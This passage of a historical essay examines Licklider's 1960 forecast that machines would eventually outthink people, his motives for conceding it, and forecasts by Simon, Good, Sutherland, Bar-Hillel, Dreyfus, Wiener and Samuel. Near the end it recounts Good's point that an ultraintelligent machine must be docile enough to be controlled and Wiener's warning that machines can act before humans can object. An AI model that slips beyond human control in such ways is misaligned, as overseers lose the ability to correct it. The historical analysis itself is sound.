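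Discounting narrows the range further, since planners usually value a distant benefit less than an immediate one. At 5 per cent a year, ten years of use are worth 7.7 times one year's benefit when the system enters service, fifteen years 10.4 times, and 500 years about 20 times. The 500-year interim is therefore worth only about 2.6 times as much as the ten-year one, though it is fifty times as long. Licklider gave neither a cost nor a discount rate, so both figures are illustrative, but any ordinary discount rate has a similar effect.

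The argument fails if the interim is shorter than the time needed to build the system, or only slightly longer. Under the lower figure from 1958, machines could work alone by 1968, so people would get three years of use from a system that needs more than four to repay its cost. A delay in construction shortens the period of use just as faster progress in artificial intelligence does. A thinking center that opened in 1975 would recover none of its cost if machines could do the work alone that year.

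The Air Force was considering both human-computer partnership and artificial intelligence, along with bionics, the attempt to copy biological systems in engineering. A sponsor might also object that money spent on partnership could have brought the better machines sooner if it had gone to artificial intelligence, but Licklider recommended paying for research on both in "The Cerebral Frontier", a draft report for an Air Force advisory panel in April 1961. He did the same at IPTO. Of the first nine organisations the office funded, four received money for artificial intelligence, and all four were also working on time-sharing.

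The two kinds of research needed much of the same equipment. Someone correcting a theorem-proving program gained as much from time-sharing as any other programmer. A successful partnership could therefore shorten the interim by speeding up the research that would end it. That lowers *T* in the formula, but the formula leaves out the benefit that early symbiotic systems would have helped produce their successors.

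### Planning for readers in 2000

Licklider went on to design systems that people would use well after 1980. His book *Libraries of the Future* (1965) looks ahead to the year 2000. *Procognitive Systems* (Smith, 2015) traces the book to a study that Licklider and his colleagues carried out at BBN, with funding from the Council on Library Resources under its president, Verner Clapp.

Licklider called the proposed library a "procognitive system", meaning one that advances knowledge. It was a more detailed version of the network of thinking centers, with four levels of computers and equipment. The outermost level held the readers' consoles, of which there would be far more than he could fit in his diagram. Telecommunication lines would connect them as needed to larger and more specialized computers. He modeled the two levels nearest the reader on the time-sharing systems that IPTO was funding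 at MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology, BBN and elsewhere.

Licklider wanted to put the reader in something like an executive's position. Readers would still do the thinking and, he hoped, make discoveries. They would tell the system what to search, transform or test, look at the result and decide what to do next. He had proposed this division of labour in 1960, and he was now planning it for twenty years after his 15-year interim was supposed to end.

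Licklider's agenda for the library project covered five research areas: information retrieval, memory organisation, language processing, communication between people and machines, and artificial intelligence, which was meant to make the library more useful to its readers. Minsky and McCarthy both helped with the work.

The choice of 2000 is only weak evidence that Licklider had lengthened his forecast, because the council that paid for the study would have expected libraries to have human readers. The book is also consistent with the 1980 date if that date applied only to military problems. But a planner who seriously expected machines to dominate thinking by 1980, or soon after, would have had little reason to design such a large system around human discovery.

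Licklider also became more careful about dates in his writing for the military. In a paper given at a congress in November 1962 and published in 1964, he argued that artificial intelligence researchers were working on problems "relevant and basic" to military command. He saw this as a reason to hope for practical results, but avoided promising an automatic command system any time soon. By then he was spending ARPA's money on the research, so others could have held him to an early date.

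In "The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968), Licklider and Robert Taylor imagined a personal set of programs named OLIVER after the pattern-recognition researcher Oliver Selfridge. It would take messages and handle routine matters for its owner, often unsupervised. In 1979, a year before the date in the Air Force estimate, Licklider published the chapter "Computers and Government". He again looked ahead to 2000, describing people working, trading and corresponding through a vast network he called the Multinet.

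### What happened to the dates

Machines were not doing much military thinking alone in 1980, though the vagueness of "much" makes it hard to say how far off the forecast was. The best candidate for such a machine is probably the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy installed on the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* that year. Once its crew switched it to automatic, it could find an incoming missile by radar, decide whether it was a threat, open fire and correct its own aim. It made a decision of military significance faster than any sailor could. But engineers had defined the problem and worked out the procedure beforehand, so Phalanx did not do the kind of problem solving the study group expected from artificial intelligence.

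People were still checking the machines in 1980. In June of that year, a faulty chip at the North American air defence headquarters caused displays at American command posts to show missiles that did not exist. Duty officers compared the displays with reports from the warning sensors and concluded that there was no attack. Because the fault was in the hardware, the incident reveals little about the state of artificial intelligence, but it does show that people were expected to do the thinking when the numbers looked wrong.

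Three years later ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, announced a large programme called Strategic Computing to build a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Two of these were designed as partnerships, and all three were still research projects. Licklider had used 1980 as the year when the interim might end, which was therefore much too early. The study group's estimate was more accurate if it meant only that such machines would not arrive before 1980.

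By 1975, most of what Licklider had described in his thinking center existed somewhere, though not in one place. BBN began selling time-sharing over telephone lines in 1963. The Arpanet, the ARPA network that became a basis of the Internet, connected its first four sites in 1969. In 1971 the US National Library of Medicine opened MEDLINE, which let people at distant terminals search for references to medical articles. Licklider had expected in 1960 that the centers would hold reference citations and numerical data but not whole papers, because storing a large part of the technical literature might cost billions of dollars. He had also pictured a few large centers, whereas the Arpanet spread its computing among many sites. A doctor searching MEDLINE got help with the clerical preparation but still had to do the thinking without the machine.

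The speech recogniser came much later. Licklider wanted computers to understand speech because "one can hardly take a military commander" away from his work and teach him to type. He thought a machine would need about 2,000 words for a truly symbiotic exchange, half of them ordinary English and half technical terms. Laboratories had already reached 98 per cent accuracy on the ten spoken digits. He reported that several organisations would gladly undertake the 2,000-word machine "on a five-year basis", provided that people spoke clearly, as in dictation, and without an unusual accent. That schedule put the recogniser in 1965, the same year as symbiosis.

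Licklider wrote that only two or three years earlier, specialists had expected speech recognition to take ten or fifteen years, because they first had to learn more about sound, language and hearing. The estimate had since fallen because computers could speed up the study of speech, and because some researchers suspected that a sufficiently sophisticated program could recognise words without much knowledge of how speech works.

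In 1971 ARPA started another five-year effort, with a target of 1,000 words. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976 with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, but it accepted only sentences that fitted a restricted grammar. Licklider ran IPTO again in 1974 and 1975, while this work was under way. In the mid-1980s an experimental IBM system took dictation with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, as long as the speaker paused after each word. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program for continuous dictation, went on sale to the public in 1997. Licklider's five years became about 25 if his "dictation style" allowed pauses, or about 37 if it didn't.

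By then, millions of people were using computers interactively with a keyboard and a mouse, so speech had not been the requirement he thought it was. The researchers he mentioned who hoped to manage without much knowledge of speech were wrong about the timetable but closer to right about the method. IBM's system relied mainly on statistics that a computer had gathered from recorded speech and large amounts of text.

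## Why an advocate of partnership conceded machine dominance

Licklider could have argued for partnership without predicting that machines would one day do the best thinking alone. His sponsors needed to know only that people would get enough years of use from the partnership. He may have included the prediction because he believed it, or because he wanted to avoid a quarrel with researchers competing for the same Air Force money. Or he may not have cared much about the distant future, because his case for building the partnership was the same whatever happened later. He could have had all three motives, so the question is how much each one explains.

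### Thinking and authority

When Licklider conceded dominance in "cerebration" to machines in 1960, he probably meant the processing of information. He had used a related word that way in "The Truly SAGE System", his August 1957 draft about thinking centers, where he wrote that scientists and engineers would combine their "cerebral data-processing" with the facilities of the machine. He did so again in 1961, when he titled a report on artificial intelligence and neighbouring subjects "The Cerebral Frontier". On this reading, a machine that dominates cerebration finds the better proof, diagnosis or battle plan, but does not gain the right to treat the patient or order the attack.

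People in Washington also distinguished between who gives the orders and who does the thinking behind them. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for better military command systems, which were to be "under ultimate civilian authority at all times" (quoted in Russell 2001, *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*). That November the Institute for Defense Analyses told ARPA that a commander's staff "must still be the dominant information processing elements" of a command system. A good enough computer could have made the institute's statement false without affecting Kennedy's requirement, and this is the kind of change Licklider was forecasting, in who does the thinking.

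It is less clear whether Licklider also conceded that machines would eventually set the goals. He wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivations "at least in the early years", but did not say who would do so later. Elsewhere in the paper, he expected computers to find their own ways to reach "stated goals", which assumes that someone states them.

Part of the difficulty is that "goal" can mean either a larger purpose or a step toward it. A medical researcher who wants to cure a disease might decide to study a particular protein. Choosing the protein takes knowledge and judgment, so it is cerebration, and a machine that dominated thinking would choose better. Wanting the cure is not an intellectual achievement, so a machine cannot outperform anyone at it. Licklider's concession covers the choice of protein. His phrase about the early years leaves open the possibility that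 people would later lose their say over the larger purpose too, but he did not pursue the idea.

### Evidence that he believed it

Four sentences before the concession, Licklider wrote that man-computer symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He offered this as his own opinion rather than granting it to an opponent. He could have expected something other than machines alone to replace symbiosis, but he named no other candidate. His heading for the passage places symbiosis between "mechanically extended man" and "artificial intelligence". He assigned mechanically extended man to the past, so if the order is historical, artificial intelligence comes next.

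Licklider thought it entirely possible that "electronic or chemical 'machines'" would outdo the brain in most of its functions, so he was not relying on the digital computer alone. He then cited programs of the day, including Gelernter's geometry prover and the general problem solver. In the next sentence, which begins "In short", he conceded machine dominance.

This is a weak argument for machine dominance. A program that does geometry like a schoolchild, mistakes included, has reached rough parity in one narrow subject, and the hope for the general problem solver concerned a single project. The passage is better evidence of what Licklider thought, because people who concede a point only to avoid a dispute do not usually gather support for it first.

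Licklider was more definite near the end of the paper. He called it "clear" that computers would eventually devise and simplify their own procedures for reaching a goal, within loose limits set by strategies that people had given them. He called the implications "far-reaching", although the results so far were only demonstrations. This claim about one ability fell well short of dominance, but the ability was important because computers that lacked it needed a human partner at every step.

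The 1957 draft supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In it, Licklider made artificial intelligence one of four steps toward building his system, along with a study of creative thinking, work on data-processing techniques and a small experimental version. He would not have included it if he had thought the field hopeless. He also expected research on artificial intelligence and research on human thinking to help each other. But the draft's passages on artificial intelligence present it as a way to improve the partnership by making the machine partly "in man's image", and they give no sign that he expected it to end the partnership.

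#### His friends in the field

Licklider had known several founders of artificial intelligence since before it had a name. Minsky attended his seminar at Harvard in the late 1940s, and the two often built electronic devices together to test theories of learning. Minsky later listed him as a mentor. He remembered a machine that Licklider built in the early 1950s, which could recognise the word "watermelon" in any sentence, whoever was speaking. (George Miller, a psychologist who worked with Licklider at the time, remembered the word as "butterfat".)

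In 1952 Licklider gave a talk on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of how the brain learns. The talk inspired Nathaniel Rochester's group at IBM to simulate a network of nerve cells on a computer. Rochester and Minsky took part in the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, where the phrase "artificial intelligence" seems to have been first used officially. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he got Minsky and McCarthy to act as consultants at BBN and also brought in a group of MIT graduate students.

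This makes it unlikely that Licklider conceded machine dominance in the distant future out of ignorance, or out of politeness to people whose work he did not follow, though it does not prove that he shared his friends' expectations. He had built a small pattern recogniser himself and knew how limited such machines were.

#### Paying for it

At IPTO, Licklider funded artificial intelligence with public money. Four organisations received funds for it in 1963: the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Newell worked; Stanford, where McCarthy had moved; MIT, where Minsky was; and the System Development Corporation in California. *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* lists artificial intelligence among the fields whose research agendas took shape during his time in office.

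Licklider gave MIT considerable freedom in choosing projects for Project MAC, the large computing effort that IPTO funded there. But he told Aspray and Norberg that some things had to be in it, including artificial intelligence. He also recalled that the Office of Naval Research was willing to fund the subject, while most other agencies were afraid to because they would not be able to defend it. Supporting it therefore carried some risk for an official.

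The funding is evidence that Licklider thought artificial intelligence would produce something useful. It is weaker evidence that he expected machines to work without people, because all four organisations were also building or using time-sharing systems, and better programs would have made computers better partners.

Licklider had another reason to expect a great deal from machines, which he did not use in the 1960 paper. During the library project of the early 1960s, his group estimated that the cost-effectiveness of computer hardware was doubling every two years. At that rate, a machine bought in 1980 would give about a thousand times as much computing for the money as one bought in 1960. Faster hardware could not supply the rules of thumb that a program needed to search intelligently, but it would let researchers try many more of them.

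### An argument worth avoiding

People often concede a point without believing it. Licklider gave a tactical reason in the same sentence as his concession, writing that it seemed "worthwhile to avoid argument".

Licklider could easily have started an argument with advocates of full automation. Around 1960 many designers of large systems regarded it as the goal, and some expected artificial intelligence to take over the jobs that still needed people. An engineer who thought this would happen soon had little reason to pay for better screens and light pens, because the operators who used them would be replaced. Licklider had confronted that attitude in his 1958 oral report to the Air Force study. He opened with a scene from popular science fiction in which the President presses a golden button, lights flash, and the computer announces that it is glad he asked that question, then told his audience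 not to expect anything like it soon. In the 1960 paper he dealt with the attitude more quickly, by conceding that machines would dominate in the distant future and discussing only the years before then.

Money was also at stake. By 1961 the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had a committee on artificial intelligence, bionics and man-computer symbiosis, and Licklider drafted its report, "The Cerebral Frontier", for the board's panel on basic research. He presented symbiosis as the most practical of the three and admitted that they overlapped. He recommended money for artificial intelligence as well as symbiosis because of the people available, whom he described as "intelligent and dedicated young research workers". Kita thinks he meant Minsky, McCarthy and others who had helped with the library project. If so, Licklider was asking the Air Force to support his own consultants, and a public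 dispute over whose approach would eventually win could have hurt all of them.

This is a plausible motive, but the draft dates from April 1961, fifteen months after the journal received his paper. It establishes that the fields were competing by then, but not that they already were in January 1960.

Tactics also don't explain why Licklider conceded so much. He could have avoided the argument by writing that nobody knew what the distant future would bring. Instead he helped his competitors, because a sponsor who heard that machines would eventually dominate thinking might have asked why the Air Force should not pay for those machines now. In 1961 Licklider's answer was to pay for both approaches, but he would have had no reason to invite the question if he had thought the forecast was false.

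Licklider's dealings with the Pentagon help show how he mixed persuasion with belief. He wanted to develop interactive computing, and the officials who hired him wanted better military command. Russell opens with Licklider's recollection that he joined the two aims by arguing that "command and control essentially depends on interactive computing". Licklider added, "It wasn't just to fund our stuff, but they really needed it". He said that once in office, he took every chance to get officials to say "interactive computing" when they described his mission.

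He also looked for projects that two groups could want for different reasons. He gave Aspray and Norberg the example of a program that could act as a Morse code operator and exchange messages with human operators. Academics found it interesting because they had to simulate how an operator plans as well as how he receives the code. The military only wanted something that worked. He said the same project would satisfy both groups as long as it included both the research problem and a working program.

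Licklider described the same mixture of promotion and belief in a June 1988 interview, *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (Pelkey, 2016). In the early days of the Arpanet, when he was running Project MAC, his researchers thought the network was a distraction, and he told them it would take at least ten per cent of their effort. "Partly that was promotion on my part", he recalled, "and partly it was true belief". Four months later he told Aspray and Norberg that he had been "a true believer in my own propaganda".

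Licklider gave these descriptions of himself late in life, and they cast his salesmanship in a flattering light. But they fit the 1960 paper, where he openly said he was avoiding an argument. In each of these cases he chose which of his beliefs to stress for a particular audience, but he didn't profess anything he is known to have disbelieved. So the tactical motive probably explains how he phrased the concession, but it gives little reason to doubt that he meant it.

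### How much the distant future mattered

Rheingold, who drew partly on Licklider's recollections from 1983, writes that Licklider did not worry much about machines surpassing human intelligence. In his account, the young researchers who had met at Dartmouth expected this at some vaguely distant time, while Licklider was more concerned with the shorter term. He left the chess-playing and translating machines to these researchers, who wanted to replace the scientist, and aimed to automate the work of the scientist's file clerk.

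Licklider could concede machine dominance and still argue for partnership. Suppose machines make the partnership pointless after *T* years. Each year of use before then keeps its full value, so the concession gives up only the years after *T*. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a partnership that begins now and ends after 50 years has about 91 per cent of the value of one that never ends, while one that ends after ten years has only about 39 per cent. Licklider could therefore be indifferent to whether machines would dominate but not to how soon, and after conceding dominance in half a sentence, he spent the next four sentences on the interim and its length.

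His later descriptions of the paper also give artificial intelligence a minor place. In 1988 he called it "just a statement about the general notion" of dividing heuristic work from routine work. He was blunter in an interview quoted in the biographical article *Joseph C. R. Licklider*, saying that almost all his time had gone on "algorithmic things that were no fun" but that he had to do for the sake of the few heuristic things that seemed important. On this account, he wrote the paper because he wanted to get rid of chores, and he had to mention machines that think alone because some readers were bound to bring them up.

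That is a fair description of most of the paper, which deals with memory, languages, displays and the sharing of computers. But artificial intelligence researchers were trying to give machines heuristics. IPTO funded the System Development Corporation partly for "heuristic programming", and Minsky's group at MIT received money to study heuristics, among other subjects.

In 1960 Licklider assigned the heuristic work to people, but three years later he was paying researchers to transfer some of it to computers. If they succeeded completely, the person in his division of labour would have nothing left to do that a machine could not. He must have seen this, since he had already written in 1957 that there was little reason to keep either partner to its original zone. He insisted on having artificial intelligence in Project MAC, so he very likely cared whether it succeeded, but he seems not to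 have cared about winning an argument over its ultimate limits.

### "(Other) enthusiasts"

Licklider wanted to avoid argument with what he called "(other) enthusiasts" for artificial intelligence. The parentheses are his, and he did not explain who else he counted as an enthusiast.

Licklider wrote that it seemed worthwhile to avoid argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence." The natural reading is that "other" meant other than himself, and that he was telling his audience, a little wryly, that he was an enthusiast too.

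Kita reads the sentence differently, and quotes it with an explanation inserted after "other" to make it mean enthusiasts other than the researchers whose papers Licklider had just listed. Kita thinks Licklider was distinguishing his idea from artificial intelligence as a route to full automation, and that he used the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" to express his opposition to such automation.

This reading has some merit, because "other" often refers back to people just mentioned, and the sentences before the concession mention many researchers. A reader who has just seen a list of a dozen papers could well take the word to mean everyone else in the field.

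The parentheses count against that reading, however. If "other" separated the researchers Licklider had cited from those he had not, the sentence would need the word, and he would have had no reason to put it in parentheses. They make more sense around an aside, which the sentence can do without, adding that Licklider belongs to the group himself.

Kita's reading also gives Licklider an odd set of opponents. It leaves Newell, Simon and Shaw out of the group he was trying to placate, although they were as likely as anyone to argue with him about the future of thinking machines. He had just cited them, and their program was his best reason for thinking that machines might outgrow their narrow specialities. Minsky and McCarthy would belong to the group, because neither appears in his list of references. But they were his friends, so it would be strange for him to treat them as outsiders to the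 field, although he did remember disagreeing with them about what interactive computing was for.

A third possibility is that Licklider considered himself an enthusiast for symbiosis, and by "other" enthusiasts meant those for artificial intelligence. This reading might work in speech, with a pause after "enthusiasts", but it is strained in print because "enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" has no break.

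Licklider most likely counted himself among the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, though one word in parentheses is weak evidence. Establishing what he believed about the distant future requires other evidence, because a person can be enthusiastic about research on artificial intelligence without expecting it to surpass human thinking, and a person outside the field can expect that it will.

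#### What the historians make of him

Kita argues more broadly that Licklider opposed full automation, and there is good evidence that he opposed it in his own time. Licklider complained about the planning of SAGE and made fun of the all-knowing machine with the golden button. But he was objecting to designing a system around abilities that no computer yet had. In 1958 he also estimated that it would be 10 to 20 years before machines alone did much military thinking, which is a short time if he doubted that they ever would.

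Kita also contrasts Licklider's scepticism with the view of Ivan Sutherland, his successor at IPTO. Sutherland expected interest in such partnerships to give way to interest in computers that deal with the world directly, though he too placed that change in "the distant future". The two men may have differed more about what to fund in the 1960s than about the long-term future of computing.

Thierry Bardini takes the forecast much more literally in *Bootstrapping* (2000), a history of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's work. He reads Licklider as predicting that machine thinking would eventually surpass human direction and become independent of it, as a stage in human evolution. The claim about surpassing is close to what Licklider wrote, but he did not say that machines would be free of human direction. He came closest when he wrote that people would set the goals at least in the early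 years. The evolutionary claim also goes further than the 1960 paper, in which the only biology is the fig tree and its wasp.

Other writers have focused more on the paper's influence. Paul Edwards, in a line that Russell quotes, called it the "universally cited founding articulation" of the movement for time-sharing and interactive computing. Edwards was right about its influence, but his description leaves out that Licklider expected the partnership to end. People who built time-shared computers seldom quoted that concession, probably because they had no need of it.

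### What he said in 1988

The best evidence outside the paper is an answer Licklider gave in October 1988, when Aspray and Norberg asked him whether the computer researchers around Cambridge had disagreed about interactive computing. He said that Minsky and McCarthy were mainly interested in artificial intelligence and tended to regard interaction as a convenient way to write their programs, "whereas I thought there was going to be this interval".

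Licklider described the interval as the time between people thinking on their own and "machines taking over". (The transcript has "man's thinking about himself", probably a slip for "by himself".) He did not know how long the interval would last, but it had looked considerable to him, and during it "working with the computer was of the essence".

At 73, three years after he stopped teaching at MIT, Licklider mentioned that he had expected machines to take over, and he used this to explain why he had cared so much about the period before. Nobody had asked him for a prediction, and he was not seeking money from an Air Force panel. As he remembered it, his friends wanted interactive computers in order to build artificial intelligence, while he thought that working with such computers would be the main thing for a long time. He disagreed with them about what to do in the meantime, but he did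 not say they were wrong about the eventual outcome.

Licklider's recollection in the interview may be unreliable, because he was speaking 28 years after the paper and was unsure of its date and several others. He may have been remembering his published sentence, and by 1988 he had also seen decades of further work on artificial intelligence. But his answer agrees with the "probably" in the 1960 paper, which later events could not have influenced.

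Licklider therefore probably believed what he conceded, though only loosely. He thought that symbiosis would probably give way to something else and that machines might well outdo the brain, but he accepted that this could take 500 years. He used the word "conceding" and moved on quickly because he wanted to avoid an argument. He might have left that sentence out if he hadn't had rivals for Air Force money, but four sentences earlier he had already told readers that the partnership would probably not be the final stage.

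## What Licklider's contemporaries expected of human-machine partnership

Licklider and several other well-informed people wrote around 1960 about how long computers would need human partners for intellectual work. Their answers ranged from about ten years to forever. Most of them knew the same few game-playing and theorem-proving programs, so they disagreed mainly about where those programs would lead.

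### Simon's ten and twenty years

Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, expected machines to match human thinking soonest. In a 1957 speech he wrote with Allen Newell, he said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" and predicted that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. That year Simon also predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and discover an important new mathematical theorem. He still stood by this prediction with three years left, according to Burck's survey of the field for *Fortune*, *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964).

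Simon's best-known forecast gave machines twenty years to become able to do "any work a man can do". It comes from his book *The New Science of Management Decision*, first published in 1960, according to *This week in The History of AI*. Other writers cite Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), which a library catalogue lists as an edition of the same book under another title. The twenty years would end in 1980 if counted from the first edition, the same year as the Air Force estimate that Licklider used, or in 1985 if counted from the second.

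Simon thought machines would master thinking before physical work. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes a 1960 essay in which Simon asked whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. He wrote that it would be surprising if computers did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving "within the next decade", but he thought replacing the eyes, hands and legs was much further off. He still expected machines to be technically capable of every human function in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years".

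But Simon did not expect people to disappear from organisations by then. He argued that what machines could do "says nothing of how we shall use them". His reason was comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if somebody else is better at everything. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, he reasoned, the computers would make the investment decisions and the executives would handle the grievances.

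For example, suppose a firm has investment decisions that would take its executives 1,000 hours and grievances that would take them 100, and it can afford ten hours of computer time, enough for the computer to finish either job. The executives would have to work 100 hours if the computer handled the investments, but 1,000 if it handled the grievances.

The arrangement depends on computer time being scarce. With twenty hours, the computer could do both jobs, and the firm would need its executives only if they cost less than the extra ten hours. Simon's argument also supports continued employment better than it supports Licklider's interim. Executives who handle grievances while a machine allocates the money still have jobs, but they are no longer making the main intellectual advances. Langlois nevertheless thinks Simon's 1960 essay has held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's more famous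 predictions about artificial intelligence.

### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, expected the partnership to end later but more suddenly. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and its successor could design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

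Licklider's interim could have faded gradually, with people contributing a little less each decade, but Good's argument implies that people might remain essential to invention until a particular machine was finished and then hardly matter. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, Good had suggested that machine brains might not be much use until they were close to the critical size, which would leave only a short transition between having no very good machines and having many. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

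Good's forecast extended to 2000, 35 years after he published it. That is more than twice Licklider's 15 years and well within Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years.

### Sutherland's mathematical laboratory

Ivan Sutherland, whom Licklider had asked to succeed him at IPTO, gave the most direct argument that partnership would become pointless. He was running the office when he spoke at a symposium in Los Angeles in February 1965, and his talk opens the proceedings, *On-Line Computing Systems* (Burgess, 1965). He used the term "on-line system" to mean a computer connected directly to whatever it deals with, such as a person at a console. An off-line system does the job by itself.

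Sutherland noted that people were talking a good deal about a semi-automated mathematical laboratory, where a mathematician could prove theorems that were out of reach without a computer. If artificial intelligence researchers built a machine that proved new theorems by itself, he said, the laboratory would be "useless". He applied the same reasoning to programming. If people could state a problem to a computer that wrote its own program for solving it, they would not need an on-line system that helped them write programs.

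He also argued from history. People first used computers on-line because nobody knew any other way. Then came the "bleak years", when computer centres kept users away from the machines for efficiency. By 1965 interest in direct use was very high again, but he did not think it could last. Within five years, he said, on-line programming would still be widely used but so commonplace that a conference on it would be out of place. General-purpose problem-solving programs might arrive soon afterwards, and then even the use of on-line programming might decline. In the distant future, computers would directly sense and act on the physical world, including the people in it.

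Taken literally, this means partnership could start declining in the 1970s. But Sutherland also warned that even the simplest tasks would be hard enough to automate to keep researchers busy for some time. He was firmer in his belief that information-processing systems could do intellectual tasks beyond any human being, and that the only question was when. He seems to have welcomed the prospect, since he ended by saying that machines would do the work and leave people free to do whatever they wished.

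Sutherland's argument does not fully address Licklider's main case for symbiosis, which was that people need a partner when they cannot yet state their problem. Sutherland's computer needs somebody to state the problem first. AI systems have begun to prove the conjectures they are given, but even a mathematician with a machine that could prove all of them could still use the laboratory to work out which conjecture is worth proving. Sutherland had part of an answer elsewhere in the talk, where he asked for computers that question their users to resolve ambiguities and mentioned Socrates, who taught by asking questions. A machine that was good enough at this questioning could take over some of the formulative thinking as well.

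### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, had worked full-time on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. In "The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages", he tried to prove this with the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it.

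In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen," an English reader who knows that the box is a toy box sees at once that the pen is an enclosure where small children play. The reader can't learn this from the sentence or from grammar, but knows roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that a computer could choose the right meaning only if it had a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he thought this too fanciful to discuss. He added that the number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite, because they can infer new ones whenever they need them.

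Bar-Hillel recommended a partnership between a machine and a human post-editor, and considered how to divide the work between them the important research question. The best division would change as computer time became cheaper and human time more expensive, and people would keep trying to reduce the human share. He saw no good reason to suppose that they could eliminate it, certainly not soon. He therefore expected the human share to shrink without reaching zero, and gave no date at which it would stop shrinking.

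The weak step was his assumption that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia. Language models trained on large amounts of text now resolve sentences like his without one. But no one had a method for this in 1960, and his conclusion was a sound guide to what to build for the next few decades.

### Dreyfus and the digital computer

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made a broader case for limits on what computers could do in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which the RAND Corporation issued in December 1965. He wrote that the alchemists were so successful at extracting mercury from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He thought artificial intelligence researchers had likewise mistaken some early successes for the first steps towards their goal.

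Dreyfus held that people process information in three ways that a digital computer cannot copy. They are aware of things at the edge of attention, as when a chess player senses that one corner of the board matters before working out any moves. They can tell the essential from the incidental. They can also act on an ambiguous situation without first removing the ambiguity. He sorted intelligent activities into four types and argued that only two could do without these abilities, so programmers could expect progress on those two but little on the others.

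Dreyfus's limit applied only to digital computers, so it did not guarantee people a permanent place. Significant progress on the other two types, he wrote, would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain. Licklider had not relied on the digital computer alone, so he could have accepted everything Dreyfus wrote about it and kept his concession, though he would have had to lengthen the interim.

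Researchers in artificial intelligence reacted strongly to Dreyfus's paper. Seymour Papert of MIT replied with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a chapter headed "Liars?" about whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties.

Dreyfus returned to partnership in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the book that grew out of his paper. He pointed to SAM (Semi-Automated Mathematics), a theorem-proving program that accepted guidance from its users and had helped settle an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. A laboratory like the one in Sutherland's example had therefore produced new mathematics. It became useful because the machine that was supposed to replace it had not yet been built, which is consistent with both Sutherland's argument and Dreyfus's.

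### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose account of goal-seeking Licklider had paraphrased, lectured in Chicago on 27 December 1959, about two weeks before Licklider's manuscript reached its journal. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener would not say exactly where the brain was superior to the machine, but he wrote that "for a long time at least" there would always be some level at which the brain was better, even if that level kept moving upwards.

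Wiener drew his levels from games. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A program one level up reviews the games it has played and adjusts its weights to those that would have picked out the winning positions. A person can go a level higher and ask how much of the past is still relevant, as a chess expert does in deciding that a fashionable opening has become outdated. Machines had already mastered the lowest level and were starting on the next. Some of Wiener's friends expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, though he would not make a prediction himself.

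Wiener was therefore close to Bar-Hillel on duration, but he worried more about a problem that could arise long before machines reached the top level. Computers work so fast that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to be useful. This can happen even though the machine remains, in theory, under human control and may be no more intelligent than its operators. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner could be bankrupt before learning that it should have stopped six months earlier.

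Licklider valued the differences between people and computers, but Wiener expected disaster wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other are coupled" for a common purpose that one of them understands only incompletely. Licklider treated the difference in speed between person and machine as a problem of cost, which time-sharing would solve. Time-sharing would not solve the problem Wiener described, because each user's machine would still act before the user could object. Licklider's military commander, with ten minutes to decide, might have to accept the computer's advice without checking it.

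Wiener therefore thought people could lose their part in the thinking while their brains were still better at some of it. To keep that part, they would have to make "quite sure" beforehand that the purpose they gave the machine was the one they wanted.

Wiener had chosen checkers partly because an IBM program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He took this as proof that machines can escape their makers' control, and he rejected the popular saying that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. The programmer, Arthur Samuel, replied in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* quotes him repeating the saying almost word for word, with an exception only for the occasional malfunction. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow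 from them.

Samuel still held this position in 1964, when he explained it to Burck. He expected programs to learn to change their own rules, write programs for other machines and even design more powerful machines, but only after a person had shown them how. He argued that people would always remain superior to machines, because showing a machine how to be intelligent took more understanding than the intelligence being imitated.

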